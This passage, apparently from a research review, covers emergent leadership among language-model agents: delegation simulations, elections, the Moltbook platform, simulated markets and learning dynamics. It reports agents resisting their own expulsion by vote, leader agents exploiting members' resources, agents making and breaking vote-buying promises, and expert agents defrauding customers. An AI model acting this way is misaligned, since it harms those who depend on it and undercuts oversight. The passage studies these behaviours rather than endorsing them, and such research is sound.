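This contrasts sharply with Papachristou and Yuan's finding that similarity matters most. Alisch and colleagues suggest that agents choose by fixed attributes when they are given a list of them, and by conversation when they meet freely. They also say that the networks in some studies, including Zhang and Krishnamurthy's, partly reflect the opportunities that researchers provided.

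The comparison is limited because the agents had no task, and agents with nothing to accomplish have little reason to keep many contacts. The repeated pairs also appeared only with one model and one set of personas, and agents on some other models kept more ties. Alisch and colleagues cite studies of live agent platforms that found unusually concentrated cores, so free contact doesn't always produce separate pairs.

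If agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's network could cut ties, a type could lose attention it had already gained. Its share of attention would then no longer be a running average that changes more slowly over time, so the convergence theorem would not apply without a new proof.

Such an experiment would have to measure current ties and follow individual agents to show a lasting hierarchy, since a type could keep its lead while its members constantly changed places. Some runs would also have to draw proposers without regard to past attention, to show whether the agents' own choices are enough to keep the same agents at the top. Other runs could start with one type far ahead, to test whether the shares return to a single equilibrium.

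The most informative test would have a prominent Explainer on a weaker model start giving wrong answers, and let its partners check those answers and leave. If they stayed, its position would be stable even though it was no longer useful to them. If they left, the glass ceiling in the original experiment probably lasted in large part because ties could never end. Experiments where agents can abandon a leader they have chosen come closer to this test.

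## Language-model agents that choose leaders and can leave them

A leader whose followers can leave has a reason to treat them well, but this reason weakens as the group grows. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this idea and simulations with language-model agents. Each agent could stay independent, join a group led by another agent or offer to lead one. Groups formed in every simulation, but no arrangement lasted. Leaders exploited their members, lost them and often attracted new ones.

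### Why the threat to leave weakens in larger groups

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the leader of a group its centre. Their model reduces a centre's authority over its members to the power to exploit them, for instance by using a member's computing budget for the centre's own work. The member can't leave until the next opportunity.

Every group pays a fixed cost per round, such as the price of a data subscription, and all its agents share that cost equally. An independent agent counts as a group of one and pays the whole cost itself. The model uses these quantities:

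| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of agents in the group, including the centre |
| $\kappa$ | Fixed cost that each group pays per round |
| $\ell$ | Cost per round to a member of giving up control |
| $d$ | Centre's gain per round from exploiting one member |
| $\alpha$ | Probability that an exploited member leaves at the next opportunity |
| $L$ | Number of rounds between opportunities to leave |
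| $\delta$ | Probability that the game continues after each round |

An independent agent pays $\kappa$, while a member that the centre treats fairly pays $\kappa/m + \ell$. Joining is worthwhile if the second amount is no larger than the first, which means that the group must have at least

$$m \geq \frac{\kappa}{\kappa - \ell}$$

agents. If the fixed cost is 12 and giving up control costs 8, the smallest worthwhile group has three agents. Its members pay $4 + 8 = 12$, the same as an independent agent. In a group of seven, they pay only 9.71.

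The centre also saves money when the group grows, but each additional member saves it less. Suppose it exploits one member for all $L$ rounds before the next opportunity to leave. Allowing for the chance that the game stops early, it expects to gain

$$d + \delta d + \dots + \delta^{L-1}d = \frac{d\,(1-\delta^L)}{1-\delta}$$

If the member then leaves, the centre's share of the fixed cost rises from $\kappa/m$ to $\kappa/(m-1)$, an increase of $\kappa/(m(m-1))$ per round. The centre pays this increase only if the game gets that far, which has probability $\delta^L$, and only if the member does leave, which has probability $\alpha$. Its expected loss over all later rounds is therefore

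$$\frac{\alpha\,\delta^L}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{m(m-1)}$$

Exploitation doesn't pay as long as the loss is at least as large as the gain. Rearranging gives the largest group whose centre is accountable, meaning that the threat of losing a member is enough to deter it:

$$m(m-1) \leq \frac{\alpha\,\kappa\,\delta^L}{d\,(1-\delta^L)}$$

With a fixed cost of 12, an exit probability of 0.5, $\delta^L = 0.9$ and an exploitation gain of 1, the right-hand side is $0.5 \times 12 \times 0.9 / 0.1 = 54$. A group of seven agents meets the condition, since $7 \times 6 = 42$, but a group of eight does not, since $8 \times 7 = 56$. If a member left, the centre would lose 0.29 per round in the group of seven and 0.21 in the group of eight, while the break-even point is 0.22. In a group of 30, it would lose only 0.014.

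Thirty agents need at least five leaders if they are all to belong to accountable groups, because each group can have at most seven agents and four groups would hold only 28. If a group needs at least three agents to be worthwhile, there can be at most ten leaders. A single leader for all 30 would require the fewest resources, but individual members could not keep it honest by threatening to leave.

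A centre can't get around the limit by exploiting several members at once, because each departure makes the next one more expensive. Longer waits between opportunities to leave do lower the limit. With the values that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used in their simulations, it changes as follows:

| Rounds between opportunities to leave | Largest accountable group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 |
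| 20 | 3 |

The limit can also fall below the smallest worthwhile size. If $\kappa = 1$, $\ell = 0.8$ and $d = 1$, with the other values unchanged, a group needs five agents to be worth joining but is accountable only up to four. Even when suitable sizes exist, the formula shows only that accountable groups are possible, and agents may still form unaccountable ones.

### Thirty agents over 20 epochs

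The simulations used 30 agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna. The fixed cost was 1, the cost of giving up control was 0.6, and the centre gained 0.4 by exploiting a member, at that member's expense. After each round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing. The period between opportunities to leave was called an epoch. According to the formulas, groups of three to seven agents were both worthwhile and accountable when an epoch lasted five rounds.

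Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five pairs of simulations, each lasting 20 epochs. In one simulation of each pair, all agents started in a single group under a randomly chosen centre. In the other, all started independent. Between epochs, five things happened:

1. Exploited members left their groups.
2. Each centre decided whether to continue.
3. The remaining members decided whether to stay.
4. Free agents could volunteer to lead, and the software picked one volunteer at random.
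5. The other free agents joined a centre or stayed independent.

The rules forced exploited members to leave, so the simulations don't show whether the agents would have left by choice. Leaving would have made sense in a group of any size, because an exploited member lost 0.6 by giving up control and 0.4 to the centre. Those losses alone equal the full cost of being independent, and the member also bore its share of the group's fixed cost.

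The two starting conditions gave these results:

| | Started in one group | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with at least two groups of 3–7 agents | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3–7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Members' share of these gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

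In each of the ten simulations, 8 to 15 of the 20 epochs had two or more groups of accountable size. The longest run of such epochs was at least two in every simulation and ten in one.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues plot every group in every epoch but give no average for the number of centres or for how long a centre kept its position. The table allows a rough estimate of the number. On average, seven to nine of the 30 agents were in groups of accountable size at any time, and the rest were in larger groups, in pairs or on their own. Seven to nine agents are enough to fill one to three groups of accountable size, and including all 30 would have taken at least five.

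Groups repeatedly grew and then lost members. Agents joined large groups because each member paid a smaller share of the cost, and some groups grew to 14 agents, twice the accountable limit. Centres exploited their members, who left at the end of the epoch to join other groups or become independent. Agents then concentrated again around old or new centres. Small groups also lost members to competing centres. The fall of a centre resembles that of a bully in Foley and colleagues' model, whose rank declines as its visitors learn to stay away.

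The pattern therefore keeps returning, but it isn't stable even in the weakest sense. The reported figures don't show whether the same agents became leaders again after each break-up.

Forming groups saved money overall, but almost all the savings went to the centres. In four of the five simulations where agents started in one group, members as a whole ended up worse off than if everyone had stayed independent. When agents started independent, members gained a little in all five simulations. Part of this difference may come from the first epoch of the one-group simulations, when a single centre could exploit 29 members who had not chosen to join it.

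### When a centre can replace its members

The formula for the largest accountable group assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations other agents could join straight away. An agent that had left could also return later, because before each new choice of group, its former centre became available to it again with probability one half.

A centre gains 2 by exploiting one member for five rounds. In a group of seven, losing that member reduces the centre's payoff by 0.024 per round, so the place has to stay empty for 84 rounds, or about 17 epochs, before the centre has lost as much as it gained. In a group of three, this takes only 12 rounds. These figures ignore the chance that the game stops, which makes exploitation slightly more attractive. A centre that expects to fill every empty place within two epochs therefore gains more than it loses by exploiting a member,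 even in the smallest worthwhile group, so no group size is both worthwhile and accountable.

The example with a fixed cost of 12 is similarly sensitive to replacement. If new members immediately replace half of those who leave, the probability of a lasting loss falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the bound falls from 54 to 27. The largest accountable group then shrinks from seven agents to five, so 30 agents need six centres. If new members replace 90% of those who leave, the largest accountable group has only two agents.

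In the simulations, centres can easily replace members who leave, partly because newcomers don't know how a centre has treated others. Agents can see how large each group is, but they learn about exploitation only when it happens to them. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, agents with reputations kept defectors out of their cluster, so a public record of how centres treated their members, which the simulations did not include, might make those who leave harder to replace.

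Chen's experiments suggest that the victims would be slow to return. After two members of an agent's own group had mistreated it, the agent divided ten points between one of them and an uninvolved member of the other group. Agents running on 14 of the 15 models gave the offender about zero. Those on the stronger models still did so 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended, even if the offenders had apologised or returned the points. If victims stay away like this, the centre would have to replace them mostly with agents that had not yet met it.

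Language-model agents can be easy to recruit. When Chen added a standing invitation from a neutral third group, between 24% and 80% of agents that nobody had mistreated paid to leave their group, compared with 1% to 7% without it. A centre that recruits might therefore refill its group by drawing members away from fair centres.

Agents also need somewhere better to go if they are to leave. When there were only two groups and one mistreated everyone in the other, the mistreated agents could leave only by joining the offenders, and almost none said they would. Chen then added the neutral group and let agents pay to move. All agents on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra paid to move, as did 30% to 72% on several other models, including some on which no agent had said it wanted to leave. In a system with only one possible leader, followers may likewise stay because they have no alternative.

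### Two models in the same situations

GPT-6 Sol is more capable than Luna. To compare how the two models use authority, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave Sol the same information Luna agents had when making their decisions, without revealing what Luna had done. Sol's answers did not affect the simulations.

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to lead | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began exploiting at least one more member | 31.8% | 41.8% |
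| – in groups of 3–7 agents | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| – in groups of more than 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| – in simulations that started in one group | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| – in simulations that started independent | 28.1% | 44.3% |

The first row covers 4,551 decisions and the second 1,988. Almost every agent was willing to lead under either model, so willingness to lead did not predict how an agent would treat its members. When Luna exploited, it usually picked a larger share of the available members than Sol did (82% against 74%), but Sol picked more members overall because it exploited much more often.

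Both models exploited more in groups above the accountable limit than in groups of three to seven, as the theory predicts. But Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either of these ranges, so it must have exploited most often in pairs, where, according to the formula, a centre has the strongest reason to be fair. A likely explanation is that pairs are too small to be worthwhile. The member pays 1.1 per round instead of the 1 it would pay alone, so the centre can expect it to leave anyway and has little to lose by exploiting it.

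The models also gave different reasons in the 440 situations where Sol exploited and Luna did not. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the written explanations into four themes. Luna mostly cited the greater burden on a centre after it loses members, a theme with an average weight of 67% for Luna and 3% for Sol. Sol mostly cited turnover, including new members replacing those who left, which averaged 65% for Sol and 15% for Luna. Luna's explanations for its restraint therefore followed the logic of the original formula, while Sol's challenged its assumption about replacement. These reasons may not have caused the decisions.

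The comparison could exaggerate how much more Sol exploits than Luna. Sol responded only to situations that Luna's choices had produced. A Luna centre that exploited everyone in the first round had no one left to exploit in the next four, while one that held back faced the same decision again every round. Situations where Luna tended to hold back are therefore probably overrepresented. In the first round of an epoch, where this matters least, the two models exploited at similar rates. Simulations in which all agents run on Sol would give a clearer comparison and show whether members still join when centres exploit more.

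Having several centres gives members a real choice only if some centres behave better than others. Centres that run on the same model might all exploit members in the same circumstances, and switching between them would then achieve little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Voting instead of leaving

An unhappy member can leave a group on its own, but it usually needs other members' votes to replace the leader. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, studied groups whose members could vote but not leave. Five agents play 20 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and can put some of them into a pool, which the software multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each token in the pool returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that contributed it, so a purely selfish agent would keep everything.

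One agent is the manager. It sees what each worker contributes and can spend its own tokens to take three times as many from a worker or give a worker three times as many. Its authority is stronger than in the delegation model, because it can also reward workers and punish those who don't contribute. In most of the experiments with a manager, the group elects one every five rounds. The candidate with the most votes wins, and the manager can vote for itself.

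Seyedin and colleagues measured how stable the hierarchy was by counting how often the manager was replaced. In groups where all agents ran on the same model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the sitting manager won 44 of 48, and in the other four, Claude and Grok agents replaced each other. Seyedin and colleagues attribute these wins to split votes. A manager that votes for itself and persuades one other agent has two votes, which is enough to beat three challengers with one vote each.

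The manager's position is much more stable than any in the delegation simulations, but this doesn't show that elections fail to remove bad leaders. In the mixed groups, agents contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases, so voters had little reason to want a new manager. A better test would be to give the job to an agent that abuses it and see whether the others vote it out.

The manager's effect on cooperation is also smaller than it first appears. Grok 3 agents contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus agents reached 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager. The results vary a lot by chance. DeepSeek V3 agents with neither messages nor a manager contributed in 64% of cases in one experiment and 97% in another.

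Unlike the leaders in the imitation models, some of these agents campaigned for the position. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen agents offered private deals, such as a reward in exchange for a vote. When it paid five tokens per round, agents on three more models also offered them, and only GPT-4o agents never did. The agents kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to outcome.

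Elections had a clearer benefit in simulations where the candidates differed in how selfish they were. Groups of eight or 20 agents shared a resource that collapsed if they took too much, and elected leaders whose prompts made them anything from altruistic to competitive. Their welfare was 55% higher than in groups without a leader, and they survived more than twice as long. Welfare was also 17% higher than with permanent leaders, but that average includes groups whose permanent leader was competitive, which did very badly. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the welfare score was 221 with a permanent leader who cared about the group and 179 with elected leaders. Elections therefore helped mainly by letting groups avoid a bad leader.

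In those simulations, the researchers measured each agent's influence by how often others mentioned it or chose it to speak next. Competitive candidates often got no votes, but in groups with an even mix of candidates they were not significantly less central to the discussion than candidates who cared about the group. An agent can therefore be prominent without having authority, as in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's network, even when the group elects its leader.

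Votes on removing an agent also depend on the prompt. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents that shared a resource voted on laws that would expel one of them, and tended to oppose their own removal. A note about duty to the community raised their willingness to be removed by 36 percentage points. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when the rules required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposal included. Language-model agents may therefore keep or remove the same leader depending on how a developer words the rules.

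### Self-organising teams with no leader to leave

Some researchers report that hierarchy emerges even when agents choose neither leaders nor partners. In an experiment with 25,000 tasks, teams of four to 256 agents worked under eight sets of rules, ranging from a central coordinator to almost complete freedom. Teams did best when agents acted in a fixed order. Each agent saw what earlier ones had done, then chose a role for itself or sat the task out. Language models judged the work and scored these teams 14% higher than those with a central coordinator.

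The researchers measured hierarchy by the longest chain of agents in which each depended on the work of the one before. The average length was 1.2 for the easiest tasks and 1.6 for the hardest, and it reached only about 2 as teams grew from four to 64 agents. These hierarchies are very shallow, and a fixed working order could produce some of this depth by itself, because agents can build only on earlier work.

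Agents rarely held a position for long. Eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, and agents generally took on new roles for each task. When the researchers removed the best-connected agents from teams of 32, the quality of the work recovered within one iteration. This shows that the teams could do without any particular well-connected agent, but it doesn't show whether another agent took its place.

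Roles were much more stable in a separate set of experiments, where agents built up a record of their skills and received work that matched it. The agents kept their specialities, but no layer of leaders formed above them, and the longest chain stayed at 1 whatever the team's size.

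## Partner choice on a live agent platform and in simulated markets

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Much like Reddit users, agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities, while people may only watch. A few agents have far more ties than the rest, but these ties are weak evidence of partner choice because the site and the agents' owners also shape them. Simulated markets give clearer evidence because a customer has to pick one seller over the others. In two such markets, language-model agents gave too much weight to speed or price, and fraud persisted in one of them.

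### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, mapped the site's first 3.5 days. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first replied to a post or comment by the second. It contains 5,981 agents and 70,145 ties:

| Measure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Median in-degree | 6 | The typical agent got replies from six others |
| Median out-degree | 1 | The typical agent replied to one other |
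| Reciprocity | 0.197 | About 20% of ties had a matching tie in the other direction |
| Degree assortativity | −0.210 | Agents with many ties mostly dealt with agents that had few |

Mean in-degree and mean out-degree are both 11.7, because every tie has a sender and a recipient. The low median out-degree therefore means that a few very active agents sent most of the ties.

An agent with many ties isn't necessarily popular. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined comments from Moltbook's first 12 days. The busiest commenter had written to 3,473 other agents, while the most popular author had received comments from 423. The 20 agents who gave the most attention and the 20 who received the most had no members in common. Hubs in the imitation models were agents that others copied, but an agent on Moltbook can become a hub by commenting widely, since other agents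 can't refuse the tie.

Reciprocity of 20% is low compared with the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites for human social networks online. But it is far above the figure of about 0.2% expected if the same number of ties connected agents at random. The comparison with random ties is not quite fair, because very active agents have so many ties that some are bound to be mutual by chance.

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, allowed for this by shuffling a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 ties from 2 February so that every agent kept its in-degree and out-degree but had different partners. Groups of three agents with mutual ties were rarer in the real network than in the shuffled ones. Busy agents were even more likely to deal with quiet ones than in the shuffled networks.

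The results on triangles conflict. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often an agent's partners are also linked to each other, was higher than in the shuffled networks and nearly all the human networks. But a direct count in a random sample of 5,000 agents showed fewer closed triangles than expected.

The shuffled networks also can't show whether Moltbook's hubs are unusual, because shuffling leaves hub concentration unchanged. Hou and Ji report that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming ties. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that, over 30 days, the top 1% of agents had 10% to 12% of all ties but 46% of betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. The top agents therefore stand out more as bridges between other agents than for their number of ties.

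Later samples contain even less mutual contact. Price and colleagues found a reciprocity of about 1%, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found 3.3% over 40 days. Agents have more time to answer each other in a longer sample, so lasting partnerships should have raised the figure. But the studies counted different things. Price and colleagues' 1% is a lower bound because they left out replies to comments, including an author's answers to commenters under its own post, and collected at most 100 comments per post.

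Price and colleagues describe this one-way attention as hierarchical. A perfect hierarchy requires one-way ties, but such ties can also form cycles, which have no order. Low reciprocity therefore doesn't show that Moltbook's agents form levels.

### What else shapes the ties

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. By default, an OpenClaw agent works through a checklist every 30 minutes. When it joins Moltbook, the site instructs it to add a step in which it fetches a file from Moltbook's server and follows the instructions in it. The site's operator can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing that file.

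Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these files to identify six changes in 40 days. Posts per day fell by half after a redesign at the start of March. Limits on how often agents could post also had an immediate effect, but advice such as "upvote good posts" had none until it became a step in the checklist. The clearest case of authority on Moltbook is therefore the operator's rather than any agent's.

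Owners have a strong influence too. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid of people and AI, because people design the agents and write their prompts. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent's behaviour depends mainly on a configuration file and much less on how other agents react to it. If so, Moltbook is hardly a coevolving network, because its ties change all the time but have little effect on how the agents behave.

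Moltbook's feed also determines which posts agents are likely to see. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, a post's upvotes were correlated with its number of comments (0.32) but barely with its length (0.06). They suggest that early upvotes move a post up the feed, which brings comments and then more upvotes. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment had a similar bias, but it favored types of agent rather than individual posts, because popular types got more chances to make proposals.

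A reply is also not the same as cooperation, since it takes an agent almost no effort and need not help anyone. About 34% of the messages in Holtz's data were exact duplicates, and some of the most common ones advertised cryptocurrencies. An account that pastes the same advertisement under posts by 1,000 different agents gains 1,000 outgoing ties. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, which limits the opportunity for the repeated exchanges that Tit-for-Tat depends on. Holtz also could not verify that every account belonged to an AI agent rather than a person or a simple bot.

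### Do the same agents stay on top?

A map of one period can't show whether agents keep their positions. The closest early evidence is that the agents who arrived first received the most upvotes. Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The median agent in the earliest group had 21 upvotes, compared with one in the latest group. The means were 1,692 and 1.9.

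This looks like preferential attachment, which Papachristou and Yuan found under controlled conditions, but there are simpler explanations. Early arrivals had up to 12 days to collect upvotes, while some of the last to arrive had only hours. The early arrivals also faced less competition, and the site may have promoted them.

The vote counts are doubtful. Price and colleagues recorded one post with 886,840 upvotes, but the highest count in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later and much larger dataset is 7,858. Either the site had removed votes in the meantime, or the later dataset lacks the most popular posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that reputation points were almost unrelated to activity, and that the agent with the most points had published only four posts.

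Most agents didn't stay long enough to hold a position. In Price and colleagues' data, 46% of accounts posted or commented exactly once. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times and found that 93% were inactive during the last two days of the sample. Two days is a short absence, so some may have come back later. Still, many ties on Moltbook probably ended because an agent stopped running, not because its partners chose to leave it.

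Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, followed agents for longer, gathering 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from late January to mid-June. They analysed 30,076 agents that were active on a regular schedule, and ranked them each week by how varied their writing was and how much it differed from other agents' writing. The rankings were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.7 between consecutive weeks.

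These rankings concern writing rather than network position, but they show that regular agents can differ in lasting ways. Their owners may be part of the reason. In interviews and a survey, owners of the more original agents said they supplied unusual material and revised it when the output became repetitive. If an agent stayed at the centre of the network for months, its owner's efforts could also be the reason.

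To test this, researchers could rank the same agents by in-degree every week, leave out those that had stopped running, and check whether the leaders kept their places. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) is a growing dataset intended for such long-term studies. Researchers would also need to account for changes to the site. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). A new owner can change both the instruction file and the feed, so a change of leaders might not be caused by the agents' choices.

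### A market where the first offer wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market for studying how agents buy and sell, built by a team mostly from Microsoft. Each customer and each business has its own agent. A customer's agent searches for businesses, messages some of them, receives proposals and pays for the one it chooses. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

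Each customer wants certain items and one or two extras, such as parking. A complete order is worth twice its average price to the customer, and an incomplete one is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants parking and dishes that cost $20 on average. Buying the dishes for $18 from a restaurant with parking leaves the customer $22 better off, while buying them for $15 from one without parking leaves the customer $15 worse off. Choosing well therefore requires asking about extras as well as comparing prices.

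When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A small example shows how this bias can concentrate a market. Ten restaurants always respond in the same order, and each customer contacts three of them at random. The customer is ten times as likely to accept the first proposal as either of the other two, so the first proposal wins in 10 of 12 cases. The fastest restaurant hears from 30% of customers and is always first, so it gets 25% of all orders:

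| Restaurant | Share of orders without the bias | Share with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 10% | 25% |
| Second fastest | 10% | 20% |
| Third fastest | 10% | 16% |
| Each of the two slowest | 10% | 2.5% |

The three fastest restaurants together get 61% of the orders. The calculation does not include food, prices or honesty. If the fastest restaurant falsely claimed to have parking, it would still get 25% of new customers. A customer that had been there could avoid it next time, but with a steady supply of new customers, the restaurant could stay at the top for as long as it remained the fastest.

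This differs from Foley and colleagues' hawk-dove model, in which bullies lost their visitors because agents learned from bad encounters. In Bansal and colleagues' market, each customer makes only one request, so the experiments show how agents choose a business but not whether they would return to a good one. The basic market also has no reviews or ratings, although researchers can add them. A record that customers share, as in Ren and colleagues' reputation system, could protect newcomers, but only if their agents waited long enough to compare proposals.

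A competitor could overtake a fast business by buying more computing power, without offering anything better. But if profits pay for that computing power, the largest business can afford to stay the fastest, and an early lead could become permanent.

#### More options, worse choices

Having more businesses to choose from did not help. Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100 and measured how much the customers' total gains fell in one of the restaurant markets:

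| Model | Fall in customers' gains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the bias towards early proposals is part of the reason. An agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive its first proposal from one of them. The replies also fill its context, the text the model has to take into account.

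In this market, a larger selection made the agent more likely to pick a bad partner. This is a problem for the idea that partner choice works better when agents have more partners to choose from. In the models of cooperation, an agent can leave a bad partner because it can find another.

The models in the experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones might be more patient, and GPT-5 might have chosen better with more reasoning. Market design also matters, because a fast response would no longer bring an advantage if the market held all proposals until a deadline and then showed them in random order.

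### Markets for expert services

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows what the customer needs but the customer often can't tell, even afterwards. For example, someone who takes a car to a mechanic may never learn whether the repair was necessary. Sellers of credence goods can therefore do too little, do too much, or charge for work they haven't done.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated these markets with GPT-5.1 agents as both experts and customers. When the agents met only once, most markets broke down. The exceptions were markets with liability rules, which hold experts responsible for the result, and markets where the experts' instructions made them care about the total benefit to both sides.

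Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and customers came back, but fraud persisted unless the experts were instructed to care about others. Many more customers took part than in markets of human players, prices were lower, and business was much more concentrated on a few experts.

The customers' attention to price helps explain why cheating experts could still attract business. Suppose a simple repair costs an expert 2 and a complex one costs 6, and customers can see which repair they get but not which one they need. Two experts charge the following:

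| | Price of simple repair | Price of complex repair | Profit on simple repair | Profit on complex repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert B | 5 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A customer who looks only at prices will choose A. But A earns 2 more from a simple repair than from a complex one, so it gains by selling the simple repair to someone who needs the complex one. B earns the same either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. Erlei and Meub found that their customers focused on price levels and overlooked the incentives that profit margins gave the experts.

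A focus on price may also explain the concentration. If all customers run on the same model and see the same prices, many will pick the same expert, whereas people differ more in how they choose.

Out-for-Tat is a poor defence in such a market because a customer that can't recognise fraud doesn't know when to leave. Reputation has the same weakness, since it can only reflect what customers notice. Erlei and Meub found that its effects were much less clear among AI agents than among people.

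The market could be highly concentrated in every round even if its leading expert kept changing. If customers all follow the lowest price, they could move together to a new expert whenever one undercuts the rest.

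## Why models with simple fixed rules fail for agents that learn

A population of imitators and a single reinforcement learner follow the same equation if the learner adjusts in very small steps. Some results about imitators therefore also apply to learning agents. But the equation leaves out much of what AI agents do. They react to their own history and position, learn at several speeds, often share a model, and sometimes copy behaviour that brought no reward.

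### How learning can resemble evolution

In the basic evolutionary models, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. The replicator equation describes this in continuous time:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(u_i - \bar{u})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of agents that use strategy $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which this share changes, $u_i$ is the strategy's payoff and $\bar{u}$ is the population's average payoff.

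*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) showed that the same equation can describe an individual learner. Here $x_i$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $i$, so an agent that cooperates 60% of the time corresponds to a population in which 60% cooperate.

The learner simply becomes more likely to repeat whatever pays. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the rule for payoffs between 0 and 1. An agent that earns $u$ from an action raises its probability from $x$ to $x + \alpha u(1-x)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and lowers the other probabilities to match. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time and the step size is 0.1. Dividing the file-swapping payoffs by 5 brings them into the right range, and the four outcomes are equally likely:

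| Agent's move | Partner's move | Payoff | Agent's new probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.6 | 53% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 50% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 45% |
| Defect | Defect | 0.2 | 49% |

On average, the probability of cooperating falls from 50% to 49.25%. The replicator equation gives the same answer. Cooperating earns 0.3 on average and the agent's overall average is 0.45, so over a time step of 0.1 the probability changes by $0.1 \times 0.5 \times (0.3 - 0.45) = -0.0075$.

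A single round can still move the agent by five percentage points, or in the wrong direction. Luck averages out only if the steps are tiny, so the result holds in the limit as the step size goes to zero. It also covers only a fixed, finite time, so it doesn't show where the agent ends up. Ianni (2011) notes that this kind of learner may never learn an equilibrium action, even if every other action earns less. An agent that is lucky with a poor action early on can almost stop trying the better one. In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin add that when their conditions fail, the replicator equation describes only part of the learning. The rest is probability matching, in which an agent chooses actions in proportion to how often they pay off.

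Tuyls and colleagues extended the link in 2003 to Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action. These agents choose action $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/\tau}$, where $Q_i$ is the estimate and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much they explore. Fan and colleagues used the same rule for choosing actions. If the temperature is constant, the probabilities follow

$$\dot{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\tau}\,(u_i - \bar{u}) - x_i\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big)$$

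The first term is the replicator equation again, and the second pushes all actions towards equal probability. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is exact only for a variant that updates the values of all actions at once, and approximate for ordinary Q-learning.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended this link in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, which derives a replicator term for learners that plan ahead and whose actions change their environment. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) obtains a similar term from individual learning, without assuming in advance how much each strategy earns. These results make it less surprising that Fan and colleagues could replace imitation with learning in the active-linking model and still get full cooperation when ties changed quickly.

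### Exploration and partners that keep learning

Even a little exploration can change the outcome. Suppose Q-learners play the active-linking game with the 20% threshold, and each choice to cooperate or defect lasts long enough for ties to adjust. With the effective payoffs from that example, the equation gives these results:

| Temperature | Cooperators needed for cooperation to spread | Final share, starting from few cooperators | Final share, starting from many |
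|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no exploration) | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | no threshold | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 | no threshold | 67% | 67% |

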